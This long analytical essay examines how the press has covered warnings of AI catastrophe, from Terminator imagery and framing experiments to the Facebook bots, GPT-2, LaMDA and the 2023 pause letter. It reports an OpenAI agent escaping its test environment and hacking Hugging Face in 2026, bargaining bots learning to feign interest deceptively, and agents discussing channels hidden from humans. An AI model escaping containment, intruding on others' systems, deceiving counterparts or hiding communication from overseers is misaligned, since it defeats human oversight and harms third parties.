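Liu, Jiang and colleagues argue that opinion leaders on social media shape how other users feel about AI in general, and that being seen as an "expert" is a crucial part of this. No published experiment appears to have kept a warning about AI catastrophe the same and changed only the person who gives it.

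Such an experiment would be fairly cheap. Researchers could show one paragraph on unintended goals to four groups at random, attributing it to Hawking, to Musk, to Russell or to nobody, and give a fifth group something unrelated to read. They could then ask everyone how likely AI catastrophe is and how reasonable the argument seems. The main difficulty would be recruiting enough people. If people's estimates have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, comparing two groups of 50 will reliably detect only differences of about 14 points or more, which is twice the rise that Georgiadis found. Detecting a difference of five points would take about 390 people per group. A second round of questions a month later would show whether the name still made a difference once readers had forgotten who said it.

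## Terminator pictures in stories about AI

Journalists linked the *Terminator* to worries about AI before Hawking made those worries famous. In late November 2012 the University of Cambridge announced plans for a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, founded by the philosopher Huw Price, the cosmologist Martin Rees and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. They planned to study dangers to humanity including AI, climate change, nuclear war and biotechnology. Higher Ed Dive, a news site about universities, quoted an article that called the project a centre for "Terminator studies".

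### The Cambridge centre in 2012

The nickname came from a journalist, not the university, and other journalists used similar imagery. The Register, a British technology site, ran the headline "Cambridge boffins fear 'Pandora's Unboxing' and RISE of the MACHINES". "Boffin" is affectionate, slightly mocking slang for a scientist. IT Pro's *Cambridge University boffins to combat rise of the machines* referred to a "Terminator-style threat" under its headline. The Next Web's *Cambridge University announces research centre to study the risk of robots* (2012) reported that the researchers planned, "believe it or not", to study a robot takeover "Terminator style".

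AP's *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans* (2012) reported a quite different argument from Price, who thought computers could become a threat when they start to direct resources towards their own goals, at the expense of things people care about. He compared this to the way people have endangered other animals by spreading across the planet and using up what those animals depend on. The press therefore had a version of the technical safety concern that didn't involve malice two years before Hawking's BBC interview.

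*Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge makes headlines* (2012), a thread on LessWrong, a discussion site where many members worry about AI catastrophe, includes one reader's rough count of *Terminator* references in 16 news stories. Eight had a picture from the films and eleven mentioned them in the text. Only *New Scientist* had no such picture and no reference to Arnold Schwarzenegger or to HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Google News listed 119 sources at the time, members had picked these 16 stories for discussion, and one person did the counting, so the true share with pictures may have been well below half. The reader also noted that the *Guardian*'s story mentioned the film only above the text. Rees had written the article itself, which was sober and mostly about other risks.

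The founders wanted attention, and a project manager at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research group, wrote in the thread that they had run a "deliberate and well-orchestrated" media campaign. They also expected some laughter. The University of Cambridge's *Ensuring the human race has a long-term future* begins by remarking that a philosopher, a software engineer and a scientist could be the start of a joke, then says that the centre is "no laughing matter". SiliconANGLE (2012) reported Price's warning, in an interview with the news agency AFP, that it would be "dangerous" to dismiss fears of a robot uprising, and then went straight on to Schwarzenegger and Skynet.

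### How common the pictures are

In December 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, complained that when the company started, "every article about us used the same Terminator photo". *The Terminator*, a review of the film in the American libertarian magazine Reason, quotes the remark, along with his admission that the greatest science fiction he knew was about AIs going rogue. Altman was recalling events from about eight years earlier and exaggerating for effect. Researchers who have counted Terminator references and pictures across AI news found far fewer.

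*From Skynet to Siri* (Obozintsev, 2018), a master's thesis at the University of Delaware, examines a random sample of 64 stories about AI that three American newspapers and CNN ran between 2007 and 2017. Nine mentioned a fictional AI, with four mentions of the *Terminator* films and three of HAL. Five of the nine used the Pandora's box frame, compared with a third of the whole sample. Because the sample is small, the true share of stories that mentioned the *Terminator* could be anywhere from about 2 to 15 per cent. Obozintsev worked from a text database, so her figures cover words, not pictures.

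Her examples from the *New York Times* are mostly about weapons. In August 2015 the paper raised the possibility of a "'Terminator'-like battlefield", and in October 2016 it called the American military's debate over how much independence to give its weapons "The Terminator Conundrum". A picture of an armed machine at least roughly suits those stories. But when the same film illustrates both autonomous weapons and superintelligence, readers can easily confuse the two. Bolton did so in the *Independent* when he attributed a warning about superintelligence to the letter on weapons.

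The best count of pictures comes from *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?* (Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues, 2025, *Journal of Science Communication*), which covers 818 images from 589 articles about AI in six German national newspapers and magazines. It compares 2019 with the year from November 2022, when ChatGPT arrived, and counts the objects in each image, since one image can show several. People were the most common, at 44 per cent of objects in 2019 and 45 per cent later. They were usually the scientists, managers or artists in the story. Robots fell from 16 to 7 per cent, while computers rose from 9 to 13 per cent.

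The share of robots fell but their number rose, because the papers printed many more articles. The percentages work out to about 35 robots in 2019 and 67 in the later year. Nearly all of the later ones were humanoid. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues concluded that the pictures generally suited the articles, since only 8 per cent of the objects that illustrated generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images, were robots. But generative AI was by far the most common subject, so it still accounted for roughly half of all the robots in that year.

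Their results cover only broadsheets and news magazines, because they found few illustrated AI articles in other publications, such as tabloids. They also counted pictures in all AI coverage, most of which has nothing to do with catastrophe. The LessWrong reader's figure of half is a share of stories about existential risk, while the 7 per cent in Germany is a share of the objects pictured in all AI stories, so the two are compatible.

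Findings from other research are mixed. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues describe an automated analysis by Zhai and colleagues (2024) in which robots were the most common type of image and grew more common between 2015 and 2019, though the paper does not name all the outlets it covered. They also cite a 2019 conference paper by Kong, who found people in 72 per cent of the *New York Times*'s pictures for AI stories and 85 per cent of *China Daily*'s. When the two newspapers showed an AI application, it was typically a humanoid robot.

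### Why critics dislike the picture

People who worry about AI catastrophe have complained about the *Terminator* for years. The researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the danger, told the podcaster Sam Harris in 2018 that everyone in the debate was annoyed with journalists who "insist on putting a picture of the Terminator on every single article". In March 2021 the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper said on a podcast that science fiction had damaged work on AI risk, because people imagine a lone time traveller and robots that hate humanity, and think "that's ridiculous".

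Critics of these pictures argue that a reader who sees a warning about AI next to a picture of an armed metal skeleton takes the film as a summary of the warning. The reader finds the film's walking robots, hatred of people and time travel absurd, and so rejects the warning too. This last step is a mistake, because a silly film about floods does not make floods less likely, but the critics say people make it anyway.

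The complaint that *Terminator* pictures make warnings about AI look ridiculous depends on how many readers find the film absurd. Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022), in *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, surveyed 1,222 Americans in spring 2020 and asked how realistically various films portray AI. For the *Terminator* series, 48.5 per cent chose unrealistic, 35.1 per cent chose realistic and the rest were not sure. The pictures could therefore make the warning look ridiculous to about half the public, while about a third might well take them as support for it.

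Experts may be more likely to react as Yudkowsky and Piper feared. In 2022 interviews reported in *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, one arts scholar said the words "artificial intelligence" bring the Terminator to mind, and almost all the participants thought superintelligence belonged in fiction. But most of them also gave a reason unrelated to films, which was that existing AI was narrow and nowhere near human intelligence.

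Other critics object that the picture makes people too afraid. The reviewer in Reason argued that murderous metal machines had left the public more "freaked out" about AI than it should be. Better Images of AI, a London non-profit, argues that pictures of robots create unrealistic expectations and hide the people accountable for AI. *Visuals of AI in the military domain*, a blog post inspired by its work and written by the political scientist Nadibaidze (2024), makes a similar point about weapons. She argued that such pictures make a robot uprising look inevitable, whereas developers and armies choose what to build and how to use it. She also cited Stuart Russell, who wants a ban on autonomous weapons. He dislikes the film because it makes them look like a future problem when armies are already developing and using them.

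One group of critics expects *Terminator* pictures to produce ridicule, and the other expects them to produce alarm. Both could be right about different readers, but they can't both be right about the average effect.

Better Images of AI commissions artists to make alternative pictures of AI that anyone can use for free, and has published a guide for people who choose illustrations. Online publications often depend on free pictures, and Nadibaidze notes that writers may have no say in the choice. She would like pictures to show the people behind AI systems and the soldiers and civilians whom the systems affect. By 2024, she wrote, many outlets had stopped using pictures of killer robots in their stories about military AI. It is hard to tell how much campaigners contributed to this change. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues suggest that German journalists stopped thinking of AI as a robot because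 they had started using ChatGPT.

A photograph of engineers at their desks is more accurate than a metal skull, but it does not show the technical safety concern, which is that a system might pursue a goal its engineers did not intend. That concern is hard to show in any single picture.

### The case for the comparison

The most thorough defence of the comparison is a post by a user called skluug on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good. Skluug argues that the film and the real concern share two premises, that people may eventually create an AI more powerful than themselves and that it may not share their goals. These premises are plausible enough to support both a popular film and a serious argument. People who ask whether AI risk is like *Terminator* are not asking about time travel, so skluug would answer yes.

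The post also corrects the common belief that Skynet hates people. In the first film it decides to exterminate humanity because it "saw all people as a threat", and in the second it fights back when its panicked operators try to pull the plug. This is Bostrom's point about staying switched on, which safety researchers call instrumental convergence. HAL kills for a similar reason, since the astronauts' plan to disconnect it would endanger its mission.

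skluug concedes that the comparison has faults. The films barely show superintelligence, because a war that people had no chance of winning would make a poor film, but this would make the real danger "worse than Terminator", not unlike it. Some researchers also expect a more gradual catastrophe. The journalist Dylan Matthews had made that case in Vox, in an article whose title promised that disaster would not look like the *Terminator* but would be "creepier". He took one scenario, by the researcher Paul Christiano, to be about machines that persuade people. Christiano replied that the influence he had in mind included control of the military, which brings the scenario much closer to the film. In a comment under skluug's post, someone who was evidently Matthews thanked the writer and admitted to not having seen *Terminator* in a while.

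According to skluug, people deny that the danger resembles *The Terminator* mainly because they don't want to sound crazy. The post calls this short-sighted and dishonest, if not deliberately so. People find the film silly largely because a machine exterminates humanity in it. If a speaker says the danger is nothing like the film and then describes a machine exterminating humanity, the audience will wonder whether it has misunderstood or the speaker is hiding something. Denials can also keep the film in the news. In May 2023 Altman told reporters at the US Capitol that people should think of AI as a "tool" and not a "creature". Fox News headlined its article *Anti-'Terminator': AI not a 'creature' working toward self-awareness, OpenAI CEO Altman says*.

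The post gives no evidence of how audiences react. Its main example of films that helped comes second-hand from the philosopher Toby Ord, who had said that *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* coincided with political support for tracking asteroids but doubted that other risks could repeat this success. When the films came out, people had also recently watched a comet hit Jupiter, and nobody in 2021 had seen an AI do anything comparable.

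I think skluug is right about the plot, but the critics were complaining about a still photograph. A picture of a metal skull does not show the operators trying to pull the plug, and a reader who hasn't seen the film lately may not remember that scene. A member of LessWrong made much the same distinction in 2012, calling the humanoid killer robot "worse than useless" as an illustration but Skynet launching every nuclear weapon "not completely far-fetched".

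### What experiments and surveys have found

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) tested words and pictures together. In March 2020, 1,936 American adults from a nationally representative panel read a short definition of AI. Each person also received, at random, one of four texts and either one of three sets of pictures or none, making sixteen combinations with about 121 people in each. One set showed the Skynet logo with a Terminator and Ultron, the villain of an *Avengers* film. Another showed Amazon's Echo Dot speaker with the logo of Apple's Siri, and the third showed two friendly-looking household robots.

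Participants then answered three questions, one each on developing AI, public funding for AI research and banning AI. The researchers scored each answer from 0 to 4, reversed the scores for the question on a ban, and averaged the three, so 4 meant the strongest support for AI.

| Text | Content | Average support |
|---|---|---|
| Social progress | AI can make people safer and solve many problems | 2.59 |
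| Both | The social progress and Pandora's box texts, in random order | 2.55 |
| None | Only the definition | 2.50 |
| Pandora's box | AI brings dangers and "could spell the end of humanity" | 2.41 |

Only the social progress and Pandora's box texts differed significantly from each other, and the difference was small. Neither differed significantly from no text, even though the Pandora's box text closely resembled Hawking's words to the BBC. Pictures alone had no significant effect (p = .25).

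But the effect of a picture depended on the text next to it. Support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who read the Pandora's box text with Skynet and Ultron, and highest, at 2.70, among those who read the social progress text with Siri and the Echo Dot. That gap of 0.48 points is larger than the separate effects of text and pictures that the paper reports, which add up to about 0.3 at most. Bingaman and colleagues suggest that people did not know what to conclude from a picture of AI without a text that had a similar message.

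The interaction explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in people's support for AI. The figures 2.22 and 2.70 are the lowest and highest of sixteen averages, and comparing extremes tends to exaggerate an effect. The paper's overall average of 2.65 does not fit its other figures, because it is higher than the average for any of the four texts.

People who saw the warning with the Skynet picture supported AI least, which slightly favours the critics who expect such pictures to cause alarm. If the picture had made the warning laughable, these people should have worried less and supported AI more. The evidence is weak because the two extreme groups saw different words as well as different pictures, so the gap between them does not show what Skynet added to the warning. More importantly, the study measured support for AI, not belief in the technical safety concern. Someone can dislike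 AI because it threatens jobs and still think extinction is a silly idea, and someone who takes the safety concern seriously may want more public money for research. The survey also had no joking headline, so it could not test the picture as newspapers used it in 2012.

An earlier experiment in Obozintsev's thesis tested text without pictures. In March 2018, 176 students read one of four versions of an article about software that recognises emotions. One version stressed its benefits, one its dangers, one had both and one had neither. The students then answered questions about their feelings and how dangerous AI was, including whether it threatened the existence of the human race. The only significant result was that students who read about both benefits and dangers felt more hopeful and enthusiastic. With more than a dozen tests, this result could easily be chance, and an article about recognising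 emotions is unlikely to make people fear extinction.

When asked what AI made them think of, most of the students mentioned some threat to humanity, whichever version they had read. Their answers included "Robot apocalypse", "Robots taking over the world" and "Skynet / The Terminator movies". Obozintsev suggests that such associations may be so ingrained that another warning adds little. This could also explain why Skynet pictures alone had no effect on Bingaman's participants, who may already have been thinking of the film.

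Nader and colleagues looked for a link between films and beliefs about AI, and found a modest one. Of the 455 people who thought entertainment portrays AI realistically, 108, or about 24 per cent, believed AI could take over the world, against 33 of 175, or 19 per cent, of those who did not. The counts don't support the paper's summary, which says that people who found entertainment realistic were more likely to see AIs as "apocalyptic robots" than to imagine them taking jobs. In that group, 247 people thought AI could replace human jobs, more than twice the number who thought it could take over the world.

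Judging from those counts alone, the gap could easily be due to chance. The paper's p-value of .005 probably comes from a test that also included people who took neither side. The survey also does not show which belief came first. Someone who already expects a takeover may find the films more realistic for that reason. People who got their information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to believe in a takeover.

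### "Skynet Day"

By the 2020s journalists could use the film's name as shorthand for AI catastrophe. Pringle (2023), in *Sam Altman says he doesn’t mind being humanity’s lightning rod*, wrote that warnings about AI ranged from "Terminator-like dystopian fears" to a forecast of 300 million disrupted jobs. In June 2026 a writer for New Kerala (2026) suggested that two recent AI stories, taken together, might remind people of the film, but acknowledged that mixing them with science fiction "may be preposterous".

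A month later, an OpenAI agent broke out of its test environment, travelled across the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company, to solve a problem. *‘Skynet Day’* (Kellman and Bahr, 2026), an Associated Press story, began, "To be fair, James Cameron did warn us," referring to the writer and director of the first *Terminator*. Fortune (2026), which carried the story, called "Skynet Day" the new shorthand for 22 July 2026 and said the film looked "more like a forecast" than speculation.

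The agent had no body or gun, and the reports describe it as trying to finish a task, not acting on a grudge. That is much closer to the technical safety concern than to the picture of a metal skull. The opening line is still half a joke, but its target has changed from people who took the film's subject seriously, in 2012, to people who ignored the film.

AP and SecurityWeek ran stories with the same opening text but different pictures. AP's *Skynet Day* (2026) has a photograph of Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, arriving at a courthouse in Oakland that April. SecurityWeek's *For Some, So-Called ‘Skynet Day’ Came too Close to Sci-Fi* has an image labelled "SkyNet".

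## Facebook's chatbots, GPT-2 and LaMDA: three smaller alarms, 2017 to 2022

Between 2017 and 2022, three AI systems set off scares in the press without doing any reported harm: a pair of bargaining chatbots at Facebook, OpenAI's text generator GPT-2 and Google's chatbot LaMDA. None of their makers had announced that AI catastrophe was near. But each scare ended in corrections, mockery or both, which could have taught readers to discount the next warning.

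### Facebook's bargaining bots

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues at Facebook's AI laboratory built chatbots that bargained over a handful of books, hats and balls (*Deal or No Deal*, 2017). Each bot had its own private values for the items, and both scored zero if they failed to agree. The researchers first trained a bot to imitate 5,808 bargaining conversations between people, which made it fluent but too willing to compromise. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a bot practises and becomes more likely to repeat wording that led to a good score.

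The bots were scored on the deals they reached, not on their English. When the researchers let both bots change during practice, the two drifted into a shorthand, with lines such as "balls have zero to me to me to me". Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, explained that a bot might repeat "the" five times to mean that it wanted five of an item. To prevent this drift, the researchers kept one bot fixed and had the other spend one round imitating people after every four rounds of practice. The drift takes up only a sentence or two of the paper. The best finished bot averaged 4.6 points to 4.2 for the people it bargained with, and the two sides reached a deal in only 57 per cent of conversations.

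Facebook wrote in a post about the work that the agents "developed their own language for negotiating", so the idea behind the later headlines came from the company. The claim alarmed hardly anyone for six weeks. On 20 June 2017 the *Atlantic* ran an article on the "non-human language", which the linguistics blog Language Log quoted. On 14 July the design site Co.Design asked in a headline whether people should stop AI from inventing languages they can't understand, but its article included Mike Lewis's explanation that the team wanted bots that could talk to people. Musk gave his speech to the American governors the next day. The fact-checking site Snopes thought it was probably no coincidence that his warning and the chatbot story were both among the top trending stories that month.

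The story changed at the end of July. *How the story of Facebook “shutting” its AI* (2017), by the Indian fact-checkers BOOM and published in Newslaundry, traces the new version to a 29 July article on the website Inquisitr, which combined the bots' odd lines with Skynet. Tech Times linked to that article, the news agency IANS cited Tech Times, and many Indian outlets took the story from IANS. IANS also wrongly placed the incident days after the quarrel between Musk and Zuckerberg.

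By 1 August the *Telegraph* had run the headline "Facebook shuts down robots after they invent their own language", and the technology site BGR had described engineers who "panic, pull plug". The *Sun* asked whether machines were taking over, and Australia's Seven News spoke of an "artificial intelligence emergency". Kevin Warwick, who had been warning about intelligent machines since the 1990s, told the *Sun* that anyone who thought this was not dangerous had "got their head in the sand". NTD repeated his remark under a comparison with the *Terminator*.

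The phrase "shut down" had some basis. Lewis told Snopes that the team had stopped the experiments in which the bots misused English, and the writer of the Co.Design article thought that reprogramming the bots had probably meant briefly switching them off. But the panic, which made the story frightening, was invented. Lewis pointed out that if changing an experiment's settings counted as shutting down AI, every AI researcher did so whenever they stopped a job on a computer.

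On 31 July, two days after the Inquisitr article, Batra called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible". Gizmodo compared the spread of the story to a game of telephone. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots* (2017) told journalists to calm down, called the programs "a pair of dumb bots" and added, "Skynet this ain't." It also quoted the machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton, who said the bots were "no more sentient than a bowl of noodles" but partly blamed corporate laboratories that promoted their work too aggressively.

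These corrections fixed only part of the record. The Independent's *Facebook's artificial intelligence robots shut down after they start talking* (2017) now has a note explaining that Facebook abandoned the experiment because the programs were not doing the work required, but the words "shut down" remain in the headline.

The corrections also overlooked how the experiment bore on the technical safety concern. Lewis assured Snopes that AI systems are "always trying to achieve the goals that were given to them by people". Safety researchers question that assumption, and his own experiment was a small, harmless exception to it. The researchers wanted bots that bargained in English, but they rewarded only the deal and got bots that bargained in something else. Batra came close to saying this when he wrote that such agents "will often find unintuitive ways to maximize reward". The paper also reports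 that bots learned to feign interest in a worthless item so they could later concede it. Quartz, which ridiculed the panic, suggested in its last lines that this learned lying might be the more concerning news.

### GPT-2 and "too dangerous to release"

GPT-2 was a language model, a program that predicts the next word of a text. OpenAI trained it on eight million web pages. Given an opening, it could continue in the same style for a page or more. On familiar subjects such as Brexit, it wrote reasonable text about half the time, but it sometimes made mistakes such as describing fires burning under water.

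OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications*, published on 14 February 2019, announced that the company was withholding the full GPT-2 model because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". It listed misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive posts and spam. Researchers got a much smaller version. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and conceded that other groups could reproduce the work. The announcement described the danger as people misusing the model, and did not suggest that GPT-2 had goals or could escape anyone's control.

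OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 did not contain the words "too dangerous", but they were in headlines within a day. The *Independent* ran *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (Cockburn, 2019). Nieman Lab's *A new AI fake-news generator may be "too dangerous to release"* (2019) put the phrase in quotation marks and kept "may". The phrase is not an unfair summary of why a company would withhold a model, but "say creators" attributes a firm judgment to people who had described an experiment they were unsure about. Readers who saw only the headline also could not tell whether the danger was spam or an AI catastrophe.

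Researchers mocked the secrecy more than the worry about fake text. On Reddit's machine learning forum, one user asked whether to publish a program that recognises handwritten digits, a standard beginner's exercise, or keep it secret for fear of misuse. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell criticised the press instead, calling one version of the headline "overwrought". Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intention but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

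Other responses were more serious. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), published the day after the announcement, made the case for releasing the model and noted that even OpenAI did not claim to be confident about the harm. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision to withhold the full model, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, gave MIT Technology Review a reason that had little to do with GPT-2. He said that if researchers one day built artificial general intelligence, they would need past examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and somebody had to create them. By that reasoning, the release was partly a rehearsal, which could be worthwhile even if GPT-2 was harmless.

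OpenAI later published the model in four sizes. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes this staged release, which left time between steps to study risks and benefits. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate how credible they found text from the different sizes.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters (adjustable numbers in the model) | Credibility out of 10 |
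|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | not reported |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The last step added little, which OpenAI gave as a reason for taking it. Synced, a technology news site, reported the full release on 5 November, nearly nine months after the announcement. OpenAI wrote that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It also reported that researchers at the Middlebury Institute had adapted GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. It said its detector caught about 95 per cent of the full model's text, a rate it considered too low to rely on alone.

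The release of the full model in November does not prove that February was a false alarm, because outsiders had access only to the smaller models until then. OpenAI also acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. Over those nine months, the two middle-sized models, which were already fairly convincing, caused no visible flood of fake news. To anyone who remembered only "too dangerous to release", though, the company had called a model dangerous and then released it.

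### LaMDA and the claim of sentience

LaMDA was a Google language model built for conversation. Blake Lemoine, an engineer in the company's Responsible AI group, talked with it at length and came to believe it was sentient. When he asked what it was afraid of, it answered that it had a deep fear of being turned off. A model trained on human writing would be likely to give such an answer whether or not it felt anything, because people have written a great deal about fearing death and about machines that fear it.

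The *Washington Post* published Lemoine's claim on 11 June 2022. Google said that a team including ethicists and technologists had reviewed his concerns and told him that the evidence did not support them. According to Fortune (2023), the company accused him of "anthropomorphizing" conversational models, or reading human qualities into them.

Most of the headlines attributed the claim to Lemoine and described it correctly. *Google employee reportedly put on leave after claiming chatbot became sentient* (Prater, 2022) was one of these, published the day after the *Post*'s story. The article also reported his comparison of the system to a child who knew physics. A day later, *A.I. experts say the Google researcher’s claim that his chatbot became ‘sentient’* (Kahn, 2022) called the claim "ridiculous" in the rest of its headline, and its first line stated that if AI researchers could agree on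 one thing, it was that Lemoine was wrong.

The rebuttal took two days, as it had for Facebook's bots, compared with nine months for GPT-2. Google had already put Lemoine on leave, and it dismissed him on 22 July, as Kantrowitz (2022) first reported in *Google Fires Blake Lemoine, Engineer Who Called Its AI Sentient*. Google said he had persistently violated its employment and data security policies, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google fires software engineer who claimed LaMDA AI chatbot is sentient*. Ars Technica reported Lemoine's confirmation that Google had sent him an email terminating his employment. Some later accounts nevertheless say he resigned.

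Sentience and catastrophe are separate questions, since the technical safety concern does not depend on a machine having feelings. Lemoine's claim was about what people might owe the machine, and a year later he compared the right relationship to the one between people and their dogs. The news reports mostly kept to that subject, but some also evoked catastrophe. TechPowerUp's *Google Fires Engineer that Claimed one of Its AIs Had Achieved Sentience* imagined "Skynet-fearing humans" waking up to the news, and the Washington Examiner wrote that, on Lemoine's account, the program had essentially come alive.

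LaMDA's answer about being turned off made the two especially easy to confuse, because resistance to being switched off is part of the technical safety concern. But LaMDA had only produced a sentence about fear in reply to a question about fear, which is not resistance.

The affair also makes ridicule of AI catastrophe harder to count. Software that searches AI news for mocking words would include the headline containing "ridiculous", although that headline mocks a claim about sentience and doesn't mention extinction. Readers may also mistake the experts' agreement that LaMDA had no feelings for agreement that AI is nothing to worry about. Critics who compared Jacob Coxon with Lemoine in September 2026 relied on a similar confusion between the two claims.

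### Do false alarms make later warnings less believable?

This is usually called the cry wolf effect, after Aesop's shepherd boy. Most of the research is about weather. University College London's Warning Research Centre (2023) states in a briefing note that when a hazard has many false alarms, warnings about it become less effective at prompting people to act, and that agencies can limit the scepticism by being open. Nautilus quotes Katharina Hembach-Stunden, who worked on a more recent study, making much the same point.

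The findings on tornadoes are more mixed. About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared areas with different false alarm rates and found that tornadoes killed and injured more people where false alarms were more common. But in the four surveys in *Cry Wolf Effect*, with 4,162 residents of the American Southeast, residents thought warnings were more accurate than they were, and a county's actual false alarm rate did not predict whether people took shelter. The two results may be compatible, because casualties depend on much besides what people tell a survey, but they do not support a simple rule that every false alarm reduces trust.

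An experiment gives clearer evidence that false alarms reduce trust. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) describes a study in which people decided whether to salt roads against ice, with advice from a forecasting program. For one group, 29 of the program's 45 recommendations to salt were false alarms, and for another, 38 of 56 were. The second group trusted the program less and followed its advice less often. The effect was moderate, but the difference in false alarm rates was also moderate, from 64 to 68 per cent. The experiment also found that people made better use of the advice when it came with a probability. OpenAI stated its doubts when it warned about GPT-2, but the *Independent*'s headline left them out.

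None of this research concerns AI, and no published study appears to have tested whether a false scare about AI makes people doubt a later warning. The comparison with weather warnings is also loose. Tornado warnings always come from the same office, and everyone knows within the hour whether they were right. In the three AI scares, a chain of websites spread a story about a secret language, a company warned about fake text, and one engineer claimed that a machine had feelings. None of them involved a safety researcher predicting a catastrophe that then failed to happen.

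Suppose, as an invented example, that a careful reader puts the chance that AI is a catastrophic danger at 10 per cent, and thinks a newspaper would print an alarming story 90 per cent of the time if the danger were real and 30 per cent of the time if it were not. The story should raise the reader's estimate to 25 per cent. If the Facebook affair then convinces the reader that the paper prints such stories 60 per cent of the time when there is no danger, the next story should raise the estimate from 10 per cent to only about 14 per cent. The newspaper has become less informative, but its mistakes never push the estimate below 10 per cent, and they give no reason to doubt a computer scientist who had nothing to do with them. Safety researchers might fear a different false alarm effect, in which readers group all such stories together as "AI scares" and discount them.

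People have used an old scare to judge a new one at least once. In early 2026 bots on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, appeared to discuss setting up private channels that humans could not read, and one science website reported that the network threatened a "total purge" of humanity. In *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026), Batra said it felt like watching "that same movie play out over and over again". Two of the most widely shared screenshots led back to people marketing messaging apps, and another showed a post that never existed.

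Kahn wrote that the Facebook bots had developed their shorthand because it earned points, whereas the Moltbook bots were probably imitating science fiction and Reddit users, and perhaps the 2017 news coverage. He also warned that bots with access to people's computers could do damage even if they were only imitating a plot, and that future agents trained mainly by reinforcement learning might well develop codes that people would struggle to monitor.

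Opinion polls are unlikely to show whether most readers were as careful. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, four months after Google dismissed Lemoine, and millions of people formed a view of AI by using it. Polls would have picked up any loss of trust from the earlier scares together with the effects of ChatGPT, and the two can't be separated because nobody had measured trust before each scare.

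## The open letters and the White House laughter of spring 2023

In ten weeks of spring 2023, warnings about AI catastrophe moved from a campaign group's website to the White House briefing room and then to the cover of Time magazine. ChatGPT was four months old at the start of that period, so many readers had already talked to a chatbot.

### The pause letter and the essay in Time

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March, but newspapers reported it a week later. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month, for at least six months. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, and governments would step in if the laboratories refused to pause. The signatories said they did not want a pause on AI development in general.

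Only part of the letter concerned AI catastrophe. The signatories asked whether people should let machines spread propaganda, automate all the jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might replace us, and "risk loss of control of our civilization". The letter did not use the word "extinction" or explain how anyone would lose control. On 31 March Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, listed the harms behind the letter as bias, disinformation, autonomous weapons, theft of intellectual property, and damage to jobs and the environment. The letter's breadth made it easy to sign but gave reporters no single danger to explain. They led with the signatories, as they had in 2015. Fortune (2023) began its report with Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak, two of more than 1,100 people who had signed by then.

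On 29 March Time published an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risk of AI catastrophe. Yudkowsky had not signed the letter because he thought it understated the problem. He argued that developers do not know how to make an AI care about people, and that a very capable system without such care would harm them even without hating them, since "you are made of atoms it can use for something else". He compared people fighting such a system to a ten-year-old playing a strong chess program, and said they would get no second attempt because the first serious failure would kill them. He concluded that the most likely result of building a superhumanly smart AI under anything like present conditions was that "literally everyone on Earth will die".

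In the essay, Yudkowsky gave a reason why a machine might do harm without malice, which Hawking had not done in his BBC interview. But he supported "most likely" mainly with comparisons. He said little about how software could come to act in the physical world, beyond remarking that some laboratories make proteins to order from emailed DNA sequences.

Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for militaries, and said governments should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". This proposal drew at least as much criticism on the Effective Altruism Forum as the forecast did. One comment under a copy of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* objected to a prominent figure calling for pre-emptive strikes, even against nuclear powers. On 31 March Yudkowsky added a note denying that he had proposed nuclear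 strikes and explaining that he meant countries should accept some risk of nuclear retaliation. The dispute fits John Kotcher's finding that a scientist lost credibility by advocating a particular remedy but not by giving a warning, although nobody measured how the essay affected Yudkowsky's credibility.

### The briefing of 30 March

On Thursday 30 March, Fox News correspondent Peter Doocy asked President Biden's press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, about both documents (official White House transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre*, 2023). The previous question was about baseball, and the reporter who asked it had called it "not a life-or-death question". Doocy began soberly, asking whether the government would regulate AI as the letter's signatories wanted. Jean-Pierre replied that the administration had already addressed a number of their concerns in its Blueprint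 for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles from October 2022, and that a "comprehensive process" was under way.

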